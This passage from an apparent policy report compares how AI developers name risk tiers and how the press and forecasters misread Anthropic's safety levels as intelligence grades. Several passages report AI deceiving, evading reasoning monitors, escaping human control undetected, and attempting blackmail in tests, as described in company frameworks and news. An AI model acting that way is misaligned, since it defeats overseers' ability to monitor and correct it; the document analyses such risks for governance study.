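OpenAI's counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, rated a model's risk in each field as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI limited development and release based on those ratings, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's library of AI policies. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped distinguishing low from medium risk in April 2025. The company kept two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

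"Critical" suggests danger or urgency, as in a patient's critical condition. People don't use the word to describe someone very clever, so a newcomer is unlikely to read it as a rank of intelligence. It also sounds final because no obvious word comes after it, whereas "level 4" leads people to expect a level 5.

The 2025 revision replaced the four original ratings, which gave every model a grade, with two thresholds that show only whether a model has reached them. This makes the tiers less like a scale. But "High" and "Critical" now describe capability instead of risk, so out of context "a High capability model" sounds like praise for the model's general ability.

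OpenAI names the field in its label, which makes readers less likely to mistake it for a measure of general intelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the "Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", the first time the company had put a model at that level. The announcement explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

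### Five stages towards AGI

OpenAI has a separate scale for progress toward AGI. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five stages, and that executives placed the company at the first stage and close to the second.

| Stage | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | take actions on a user's behalf |
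| 4 | Innovators | help with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | do the work of a whole organisation |

None of these stages mentions a danger or a safeguard. They form a rougher scale than "Levels of AGI" because they describe roles without setting a standard of performance, but they are clearly meant to track AI's progress.

OpenAI uses words for risk and numbers for progress, so someone who wants to know how close it thinks it is to AGI can ask which stage it has reached, without using the risk labels. Anthropic had published no comparable scale of progress, so apart from version numbers, the ASLs were the only numbers on its models that seemed to go up with progress. This probably encouraged people to read them as a scale of intelligence, but that is a guess, and no one has measured it.

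OpenAI's stages may also have added to the confusion about Anthropic's levels. Both scales start at 1 and had a fifth step, and people call the steps of both "levels". Someone who has heard that OpenAI's level 4 means AI that can invent things could easily assume that ASL-4 means the same.

### OpenAI's numbered tiers

OpenAI now uses both words and numbers to name its risk tiers. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. This document numbers the tiers from 1 to 3. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, it defines Tiers 2 and 3 in nearly the same way as the Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical. OpenAI continues to use both documents.

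The word "tier" probably comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As METR quotes it, the code requires companies that sign it to define "systemic risk tiers" for each danger, in terms of what models can do. The tiers don't have to be numbered, but the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, so a company has to add or redefine tiers whenever a model reaches the top one. Astra appears to have reached the top tier for cyberattacks, since the definition it met is almost word for word that of Tier 3. A "Tier 4" would be easy to add, and a scale that grows each time models improve looks much like a scale of progress.

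The tiers for cyberattacks and weapons describe particular harms, but the tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, are much closer to a scale of general ability.

| Tier | Ability compared with people | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reliably finishes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of experts | deceives only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting |
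| 2 | has about the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks, with some strengths and weaknesses | reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | outdoes the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | may escape human control without monitors being able to detect it reliably |

The middle column could almost serve as a scale of general intelligence. Its last entry resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. There is a better case for equating Tier 3 for loss of control with AGI than for equating ASL-4 with AGI.

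The case for reading OpenAI's tiers as a scale of general intelligence is incomplete because each tier also includes a degree of deception. The definitions don't specify where to place a model that outperformed every expert but was still easy to monitor. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

The wording may change again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

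### Google DeepMind's named levels

Google DeepMind numbers its levels but puts the name of a danger before each number. Its Critical Capability Levels mark where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines five and recommends a security level for each. In the table, "uplift" means extra help for an attacker, and "ML R&D" means research and development in machine learning.

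| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security, September 2025 | Recommended security, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 | 2 | 2+ |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | 4 | 4 |

Every capability level in the table is a "level 1". A model that can help with a serious cyberattack has the same number as one that can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost, so nobody can use the numbers to rank models by intelligence. Only the names distinguish the levels, and until Google DeepMind defines a level 2, it could drop the numbers without losing any information.

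The security levels, which follow RAND's scale for protecting model weights, do vary. The first three rows share a level, and the two ML R&D rows call for levels 3 and 4. Because the security levels are named separately, Google DeepMind was able to raise the recommendation in three rows to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, without changing its definitions of the dangerous abilities. When Anthropic used one number for both a model and its safeguards, readers could not easily have told a change in the safeguards from a change in the model.

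A model at ML R&D automation level 1 should have level 4 security, which a careless reader could still misread as "a level 4 model". Researchers at the same company also proposed "Levels of AGI", another numbered scale. But such mistakes are fairly hard to make, because each number comes with a noun that shows what it counts.

Google DeepMind has also removed some wording that made its levels sound like grades of general intelligence. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, treated autonomy as a separate risk, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The framework no longer has a separate heading for autonomy, which is a broad ability useful for almost any long task.

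A clearer example is "Instrumental Reasoning", which had levels 1 and 2 in the September 2025 version. Instrumental reasoning means working out steps towards a goal, and the worry was that a model might use it to get around human oversight. Numbering levels of a kind of reasoning is about as close as a risk policy can get to numbering levels of intelligence. In version 3.1, the company kept the definition of level 1 nearly word for word but dropped the number and renamed it the "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level", a name that draws attention to what the model might do to its overseers. Tracked Capability Levels are a new group for risks that begin before a Critical Capability Level.

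The company's publicity is less careful. In its announcement of the September 2025 version, three staff members wrote of staying ahead of risks "as capabilities advance toward artificial general intelligence" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI likewise begins the Preparedness Framework with its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Both companies mention AGI as context for their policies, but their threshold definitions do not depend on it.

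### Numbers for safeguards at G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, numbers its safeguards much as Anthropic does, but its level names make clear that the numbers refer to safeguards. It has four Deployment Mitigation Levels for protection against misuse and four Security Mitigation Levels for protection against theft. It does not number the dangerous abilities themselves, which are in biology and cyberattacks.

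G42's wording makes it clearer than any of the other schemes that the levels describe safeguards. "Mitigation" can only refer to what the company does about a risk, so "Mitigation Level 4 means near-AGI" sounds odd even to someone who knows nothing about the policy. The two series of levels also make it clear that a model might need strong protection against theft but less against misuse. Anthropic allows for the same split, but to see this, a reader has to know that ASL-3 has separate standards for deployment and security.

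A scale can have a clear name and still have levels that are hard to tell apart. As METR quotes G42's policy, Security Mitigation Levels 3 and 4 should both withstand determined, state-supported theft attempts, and their definitions differ very little beyond the words "advanced" and "maximum". A descriptive name also helps less if a summary shortens it. G42's own online summary labels the entries only "Level 1" to "Level 4", so anyone who copied them without the title would have just the numbers.

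### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft uses the four labels that OpenAI started with. According to the policy text that METR quotes, Microsoft rates each tracked ability as a low, medium, high or critical risk, and aims to apply enough safeguards to keep the model at medium. Safeguards can therefore lower a model's rating from high to medium, which would make no sense if the rating measured intelligence.

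One of Microsoft's definitions does describe something like general ability. A model is at High for "advanced autonomy" if it can do a range of generalist tasks that would take a person several days, and recover from complicated errors. It also qualifies if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. The tier's name discourages reading it as a level of intelligence, but the first criterion could easily be used in a scale of general intelligence.

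Meta's tiers are harder to read as a scale of general intelligence because two of the labels come with instructions. "High" is paired with "Do not release" and "Critical" with "Stop development", so readers learn what the company will do before they learn anything about the model. Amazon sets only one threshold for each danger, so it has no series of levels to read as a scale.

### Magic's coding score

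By contrast, the AI start-up Magic, which develops coding models, called its 2024 policy the "AGI Readiness Policy." Magic would start its main safety procedure if a model correctly answered more than 50% of the ordinary programming problems in the benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of training. It would then add a full system of tests for dangerous abilities, and plans for dealing with them, before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the tests were not ready in time, it would halt development.

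A newcomer could reasonably conclude that the policy measures progress towards AGI and that a score of 50% is one step in that progress. The title presents safety measures as preparation for AGI, and the trigger is a test of useful skill that doesn't mention harm.

The rest of Magic's policy is more conventional. Once a model's coding score sets off the trigger, Magic looks for four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and possibly biological weapons. One example threshold is a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least 90%. The coding score alone cannot show that a model has any of these dangers.

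Other developers also use general performance to decide when to test. Google DeepMind considers scores on general benchmarks when deciding whether a new version of a model needs another full assessment. The South Korean company Naver planned to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold, possibly using computing power as the indicator. Anthropic's fourfold rule served a similar purpose. Magic differs mainly in giving the score more prominence and in choosing a fixed threshold on a public benchmark.

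The score would be a poor measure of general intelligence in any case, because it covers only programming. A system that could only write code would trigger the procedure, while one that excelled at law, medicine and history might not. The threshold is also out of date. The model-testing company Vals AI listed a top score of 90.52% on its *LiveCodeBench* results page in September 2026, and it no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the leading scores are all close to the maximum. Magic had apparently not revised its wording by December 2025, since METR's list of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recorded no update to it.

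## How readers and the press have retold the levels

People outside the AI companies have described an AI Safety Level as a set of safeguards, a grade of danger or a degree of intelligence, sometimes all in one article. The examples below come from about twenty hand-picked news reports, forecasting questions, explainers and forum posts, so they show that each reading exists but not how common it is. Some of the pages are careless and at least one looks machine-written, so they can illustrate a reading but aren't reliable sources on the policy itself.

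### Safeguards

Several reports on the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 used the ASL number to name the protections. Perrigo wrote that the stricter safety measures were "known internally as AI Safety Level 3". In the same article, Perrigo described ASL-4 as arriving at about the time when models can seriously threaten national security or do AI research on their own. This treats the safeguards and the models as separate things that should arrive together.

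NBC DFW, a Texas television station, reported that Anthropic had "activated a tighter artificial intelligence control" as a precaution. This wording treats the level as a set of safeguards, since a company can't activate a degree of intelligence. The trade site TechRepublic wrote in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the levels "match security to the model's functionality". This also treats them as safeguards, though "functionality" could mean everything a model does, when only a few dangerous abilities counted.

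Some reference pages also tie the levels to safeguards rather than to general intelligence. The summary in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers the October 2024 version, describes the policy as requiring "ASL-2 standards for current models". A 2026 explainer, Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety Levels (ASL) Explained*, calls the levels "the rungs of a governance ladder" without implying a ladder of intelligence. It presents them as setting out which safeguards must be in place as a model gets more capable.

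Some people have also kept the laboratory sense. In an online debate about the first version of the policy, one commenter argued that a model would have to pass from ASL-2 to ASL-3 at some point, and that it was safer for this to happen "in an ASL-3 lab than an ASL-2 lab". Here the number describes the lab, as in "BSL-3 lab", and an ASL-3 lab could house an ASL-2 model. But the same commenter also wrote of "ASL-2 models", and compared lowering a model's level to demoting a pathogen from BSL-4 to BSL-3 once a treatment exists. Even someone who knew the biosafety comparison well used the number for both the safeguards and the thing they guard against.

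### Danger

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered Opus 4 "so powerful that, for the first time, it's classifying it as a Level 3". Axios treated the level as a label for the danger, describing Level 3 as "significantly higher risk" and then mentioning the safety measures as a result of the classification.

The phrase "so powerful that" has some basis in Anthropic's announcement, which gave the principle that "increasingly capable AI models warrant increasingly strong deployment and security protections". A reporter in a hurry could easily shorten the principle that way, but the phrase omits Anthropic's doubt about whether Opus 4 was over the threshold. Axios did explain further down that the ranking was largely about nuclear and biological weapons. But most of the article is about the model's attempts at blackmail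 and deception in tests, so a reader could easily conclude that Level 3 is the level at which AI starts to scheme.

Axios also put Opus 4 on a "four-point scale", although Anthropic's levels had no fixed top. If the scale ended at 4, the level after Opus 4's would be the last, so readers may expect ASL-4 to mean AGI or something close to it.

Other outlets repeated the phrase. The Post Millennial, crediting Axios, wrote that the model was at "level three on the company's four-point scale". The American Bazaar, citing Anthropic, wrote that it was "so powerful that it has been classified as a level three risk". Probably only one of the three outlets misread the levels and the other two copied the mistake, which is another reason not to count examples.

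Other reports mix the readings. Fortune (2025) referred to Anthropic's "stricter safety protocols" and, in the same sentence, to the company "categorizing" the model under ASL-3. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) says the decision shows "just how powerful and potentially dangerous" AI has become, then in the next sentence describes ASL-3 as a classification that brings in safeguards. A reader could take any of the three meanings from those two sentences.

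Old definitions also remained in use. When Claude 4 launched, Xataka On explained the levels using the 2023 definitions, which left ASL-4 undefined because it went beyond "today's capabilities". Anthropic had stopped using "ASL" for kinds of models seven months before the launch.

### What forecasters had to decide

A forecasting question has to define what counts as a yes, so it is a stricter test of a definition than a news report is. On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, traders in the market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* bet on whether Anthropic would say so "without hedging" by the end of 2025. When the company launched Opus 4 under ASL-3, the market's creator prepared to settle the question as yes. A trader objected that Anthropic was "specifically not claiming that Claude Opus 4 is ASL-3", only that it couldn't rule this out, and the creator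 agreed to wait.

Some months later, a blog post quoted the same market at 37%. By then Anthropic had been selling a model under ASL-3 protections since May, so the answer would have been obvious if the question had been about protections. Bettors were still unsure because the question was about the model itself. Manifold users have also asked what year a lab will release a model "under ASL-4 measures", which avoids the problem.

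*When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, another market opened after the launch, describes the company, rather than a model, as reaching the level. Its creator told bettors that the detailed criteria "closely track the intuitive spirit of the question". That spirit is hard to identify, because the background text lists one threshold for weapons and two for AI research, with a warning that one of the research thresholds might not require ASL-4 at all. Metaculus (2025), a forecasting site, hosted a narrower question that June about when Anthropic would first report a model at "CBRN risk level 4". This question specified the danger being forecast, but only three people had answered it.

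Forecasters kept using the term "ASL-4" after Anthropic stopped defining future levels. In November 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would make an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination before May 21, 2027. This could be either a statement that a model had crossed the next threshold for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, or the activation of equivalent safeguards. "ASL-4" in this forecast can therefore mean either the danger or the protections.

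FutureSearch also considered a stock-market filing from the same month, in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on expected progress and an overall acceleration, not on capabilities its current models had demonstrated. FutureSearch didn't count the filing as a yes because it named no model. A threshold that a company can meet without any particular model meeting it is poorly suited to a scale of model intelligence.

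### Intelligence

*AI and Biological Risk*, the blog post that quoted the Manifold market, dates from after August 2025. It describes Anthropic's weapons thresholds accurately but then calls the ASLs "general capability thresholds". "General" may only mean that the levels cover several fields, but a newcomer would probably take it to mean general intelligence.

The post's forecast counts against the idea that ASL-4 means near-AGI. The post puts a model that reaches CBRN-4 at ASL-4. Its version of that threshold is AI that can help experts develop new biological weapons, which it forecasts for late 2026. It mentions AGI only for a harder step, AI that could guide novices through such research. It forecasts that ability, which "may be close to" AGI, for early 2028, more than a year after ASL-4.

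An undated reference page called *AI Safety Levels* defines the two lowest levels by generations of models, with ASL-1 as "Below GPT-2" and ASL-2 as the "early GPT era", and defines the levels from ASL-3 up by how much harm a model could do. The ASL-2 entry is wrong, since Anthropic was still releasing models under ASL-2 in 2025. The page may have got "Below GPT-2" from Anthropic's example of an ASL-1 system, a language model from 2018, the year before GPT-2 came out. Treating that example as the upper limit of ASL-1 would be enough to make a scale of danger look like a history of AI progress.

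EgoistAI's 2026 article *Anthropic's Safety Roadmap* is subtitled "When AI Gets Too Smart to Ignore" and calls the policy "a capability roadmap hiding in plain sight". The page still contains a notice about saving the article to a file, so a program apparently wrote it.

The clearest pairing of a level with AGI is also one of the earliest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed its own rules for AI in *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023), about six weeks after Anthropic's first policy. The proposal used Anthropic's names for the levels. In its summary table, *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), the entry for ASL-4 begins "AGI potential". The entry covers systems that could enable AGI, alone or together with other techniques. AGI here means AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human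 expert.

FLI's table is closer to a scale of general ability than Anthropic's is in two other ways. Its hardware triggers for ASL-3 and ASL-4 are 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ computing operations, a tenfold difference that doesn't depend on what the model is good at. A system can also qualify for ASL-3 by counting as a "very capable" foundation model under European law, whether or not it poses a particular danger.

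FLI redefined the levels rather than misreading them. The table credits Anthropic only with levels 1 to 3, and Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined. Someone who says ASL-4 means near-AGI could be quoting FLI correctly, and would be wrong only if they attributed that definition to Anthropic.

### How the meaning shifts

Four small changes can turn the safeguard reading into "ASL-4 means near-AGI." The sentences in the middle column are invented, and the right-hand column gives a retelling with similar wording.

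| Change | How the sentence then reads | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. | Perrigo |
| The safeguards drop out | ASL-3 means that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon. | Xataka On |
| The model takes the label | Opus 4 is an ASL-3 model, so it could help a novice make a biological weapon. | Fortune |
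| The named danger drops out | Opus 4 is so powerful that it is ASL-3. | The American Bazaar |
| The number appears beside AGI | ASL-4 will be close to AGI. | Future of Life Institute |

Each change is tempting because the shorter sentence is nearly true, but it leaves out both the safeguards and Anthropic's uncertainty. For example, the Obsolete newsletter article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, written on the day of the launch, describes Anthropic as announcing "Claude 4 Opus reaching ASL-3". The next sentence explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3.

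The last change can happen without anyone stating that a level equals AGI. A post in an online investment community, *Alex Fridman interviewed Dario Amodei, CEO of Claude*, calls the levels "a system to measure danger". It also gives each level a year, with ASL-4 likely in 2026, below a prediction of superintelligent AI by 2026 or 2027, and readers can connect the two themselves. In a later proposal, the Future of Life Institute compared its own risk tiers to Anthropic's levels and to the legal classification of drugs. The comparison is about how strict the controls are, but it appears under a heading about AGI.

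The changes are in logical rather than chronological order. FLI's table came before nearly all the other examples, and it placed ASL-4 next to AGI while keeping a full column of safeguards.

### Experiments on other numbered scales

Nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment on how people understand ASL numbers. The closest evidence comes from research on natural hazards, which has tested how people respond to a number that measures less than it appears to.

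The Saffir-Simpson scale rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by wind speed alone. Yet wind causes only about 8% of deaths from US hurricanes, while storm surge, the seawater a storm pushes ashore, causes 49% and rain causes 27%. Hurricane Katrina was a Category 3 storm and killed more than 1,800 people, mostly because of flooding.

Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, compared this scale with a newer one that rates wind, surge and rain separately and then combines them. The combined category is the highest of the three, much as a model's required ASL was the highest that any one danger called for, but it goes up one more if two serious hazards tie. In late 2024, 4,000 residents of coastal US states were randomly assigned to one of the scales and read warnings about ten invented storms. Both groups saw the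 same wind speeds, surge heights and rainfall, and only the categories differed. "Hurricane Nu", with weak winds and 31 inches of rain, was a Category 1 on the old scale and a Category 5 on the new one.

People who saw the wind-only scale identified the main hazard in an average of 1.3 storms out of ten, and those who saw the new scale did so in 3.7. Both scores are low partly because the strict marking accepted only one answer, even when two hazards tied. Looser marking doubled the overall average, and people who saw the new scale still scored higher.

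Mol and colleagues also estimated how much each hazard affected people's stated intention to leave home. The figures below follow from their estimates, and only their relative size matters.

| Effect of one more category of | Wind-only scale | Three-hazard scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.447 | 0.342 |
| Rain | 0.154 | 0.324 |
| Storm surge | −0.022 | 0.078 |

With the wind-only scale, an extra category of wind counted almost three times as much as an extra category of rain, and surge, the deadliest hazard, didn't make people any more likely to leave. We would expect this if people took the wind category as the storm's overall severity, even when given the other facts. But it doesn't prove they did, because none of the reported questions asked what a category measures, and people may find miles per hour easier to judge than feet of surge.

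The new scale changed what people understood more than what they planned to do. For the four storms that it rated at least two categories higher than the old scale did, the average intention to leave was 4.3 out of 5 with the new scale and 4.1 with the old. For two storms that both scales put in the same category, the average was lower with the new scale, at 2.7 compared with 3.1. Mol and colleagues suggest that eight feet of surge sounds alarming by itself, but people are reassured when the warning labels the storm as only a Category 2.

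The experiment supports labels that name the danger, such as OpenAI's "Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" or Anthropic's newer "CB-1". It is much weaker evidence that people commonly mistake ASLs for a measure of intelligence. People who read too much into a hurricane's category mistake one hazard for all of them, but the category does measure the storm. Reading an ASL as intelligence treats a company's response as a property of the model, which is more like inferring wind speed from an evacuation order. Participants also had to imagine their own homes flooding, whereas most readers of AI news have no decision to make and may read less carefully.

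*A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) analyses a 2019 survey of 3,195 skiers, snowmobilers and other visitors to the North American backcountry. The survey asked people to place each of the scale's five levels on a line from 0 to 100. About 65% saw the levels as evenly spaced, although specialists think the danger rises much more steeply towards the top. People with less training and fewer days in the mountains relied most on the rating. If newcomers to AI policy read the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the same way, they will assume that ASL-4 is as far above ASL-3 as ASL-3 is above ASL-2. The investment post similarly allowed one year per level. Unlike the avalanche scale, the ASLs have no correct spacing, because Anthropic never set any distance between them.

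Morgan and colleagues also describe a 2009 test in which the market research firm Ipsos Reid showed people new descriptions of the avalanche danger levels. With the descriptions alone, they chose safer terrain for the middle level, "Considerable", than people did with the old definitions. When the familiar word appeared next to the new description, they went back to their original choices. Anthropic likewise tried to fix the meaning of "ASL" in October 2024 by rewriting the definition, but kept the name and the numbers. Backcountry visitors had years of experience with the word "Considerable", however, while most people who come across "ASL-4" can fall back only on what the number suggests.

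## Whether the levels rise with general ability

Up to February 2026, Claude models under ASL-3 were nearly always better at programming than those under ASL-2. The table compares their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Each score is the percentage of problems the model solved, according to Anthropic's launch announcements. The table leaves out the higher scores that some announcements also gave for letting the model make many attempts and submit the best one.

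| Model | Released | ASL | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 2 | no score |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 2 | no score |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 2 | 33.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | October 2024 | 2 | 49.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | November 2024 | 2 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 2 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 2 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 | 72.5 |
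| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3 | 74.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 3 | 77.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 2 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 | 79.6 |

Of the Claude models with programming scores, six were at ASL-2 and six at ASL-3. If each ASL-2 model is paired with each ASL-3 model, the ASL-3 model has the higher score in 34 of the 36 pairs.

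Much of this agreement comes from when the models were released. Anthropic did not use ASL-3 before May 2025, and its models improved every year, so older models would have had both lower scores and lower levels whatever the levels measured. Among models released since May 2025, the expected order holds in 10 of 12 pairs, but those pairs include only two ASL-2 models.

SWE-bench Verified covers only programming, but Anthropic's assessment of its models' overall ability shows a similar pattern. Its February 2026 Risk Report called Opus 4.6 its best model and "strong enough that we require ASL-3 protections". It described Sonnet 4.6 as less capable but still strong enough to require ASL-3, and Haiku 4.5 as less capable than Sonnet 4.5 and not in need of ASL-3. These notes appear in a column on capability, and they read as if ASL-3 began at a certain point on a scale of ability. An appendix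 to the report describes ASL-3 more specifically, as safeguards for models that could be of real help with the most serious threats if anyone could use them without restriction.

### Sonnet 4 and Opus 4

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 practically tied on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, although Anthropic put Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of one problem in 500, and chance alone could move either score by about two points. Anthropic also considered Opus 4 the more capable model overall. The comparison therefore does not show that the model at the lower level was more intelligent.

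Programming ability had little to do with why Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 got different safety levels. The two models were equally good at software engineering, one of the main things Anthropic's customers paid for. Opus 4 got the higher level because it was more useful to people planning a biological weapon, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, is a similar case. It matched Opus 4 at programming five months later but stayed at ASL-2. Both exceptions among the 36 pairs involve Opus 4, which Anthropic had decided to protect more strongly before it had the test results. If Anthropic had waited for a model that clearly needed ASL-3, the table might have had no exceptions. The order of the levels therefore depends partly on how cautious Anthropic was about Opus 4 in 2025.

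### Eighteen months at ASL-3

Between May and November 2025, the best score of an ASL-3 model on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.5% to 80.9%, so the share of unsolved problems fell by almost a third. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz calls keeping the November model at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision".

Much larger gains followed, beginning in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes as several release cycles ahead of Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced a model that led on nearly every benchmark the company had tried, with wider margins on longer and more complex tasks.

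The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of the total change. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people were paid to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Going from almost none of these projects to two in five is a big step towards what most people mean by AGI.

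Anthropic announced no higher ASL in that time. Mowshowitz noted in August 2026 that security for the models' weights was still at ASL-3. So the label changed between two models that were equally good at programming, then stayed the same through the largest improvement yet in the general ability of Anthropic's models.

A defender of the intelligence reading can reply that ASLs still measure intelligence, only coarsely. "Levels of AGI" also has wide steps, and a model can improve a great deal within one of them. That is a fair reply to the claim that ASLs put models in the wrong order, but it implies that we can learn very little from an ASL about the models people now use. The level also stayed the same because Anthropic stopped defining future levels in February 2026, so after that its models had no higher level to reach, however intelligent they became.

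The June release also separated ability from safeguards more clearly than any earlier one, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asked about certain sensitive topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted. A scale that ranked models by their safeguards could therefore put Fable above Mythos.

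### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's recent system cards give separate findings on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, whereas earlier cards led up to a single ASL decision. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, explains that Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company has to discuss how it changes the last Risk Report.

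This gives general ability a more prominent place than before. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier set by its most capable model. In June it called Sonnet 5 its best Sonnet but less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, and in July it wrote that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Each comparison opens the summary of the risk findings. Anthropic seems to reason that a model no more capable than one it has already assessed is unlikely to bring a new danger. That is a reasonable shortcut, and like the intelligence reading, it assumes that danger grows with general ability.

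The findings on risk don't always follow ability, however. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz adds that the company retroactively changed its February rating to "low" as well. That revision reflected a change in Anthropic's confidence in its own assessment, since the February models were the same.

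The cards use two labels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 for developing new ones. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

One of the November tests shows how a very able model can fall short of a particular dangerous capability. According to the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), people had 16 hours to work with the model on a research problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of 16 people thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3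 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. It was excellent at searching the literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, and CB-2 depends on that judgement.

### How closely dangerous knowledge follows general ability

Across large groups of language models, those with more general ability also tend to know more that would be useful for making weapons. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard benchmarks and gave each model a single general-ability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models (the first principal component). They checked how closely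 the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by general ability.

One of the benchmarks was WMDP, several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security meant to measure knowledge useful in an attack. Scores on it correlated strongly with general ability. The models tested are now far out of date, and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, but the result supports what Anthropic's staff assumed when they described models as not yet "smart" enough to be dangerous.

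More recent work shows that two models of the same general ability can differ widely in what they know about weapons, and that developers can create this difference on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing texts on dangerous biology from the training data. Compared with models trained on all the data, the filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated tests. These were small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and a model with strong reasoning skills might work out some of what it had never read.

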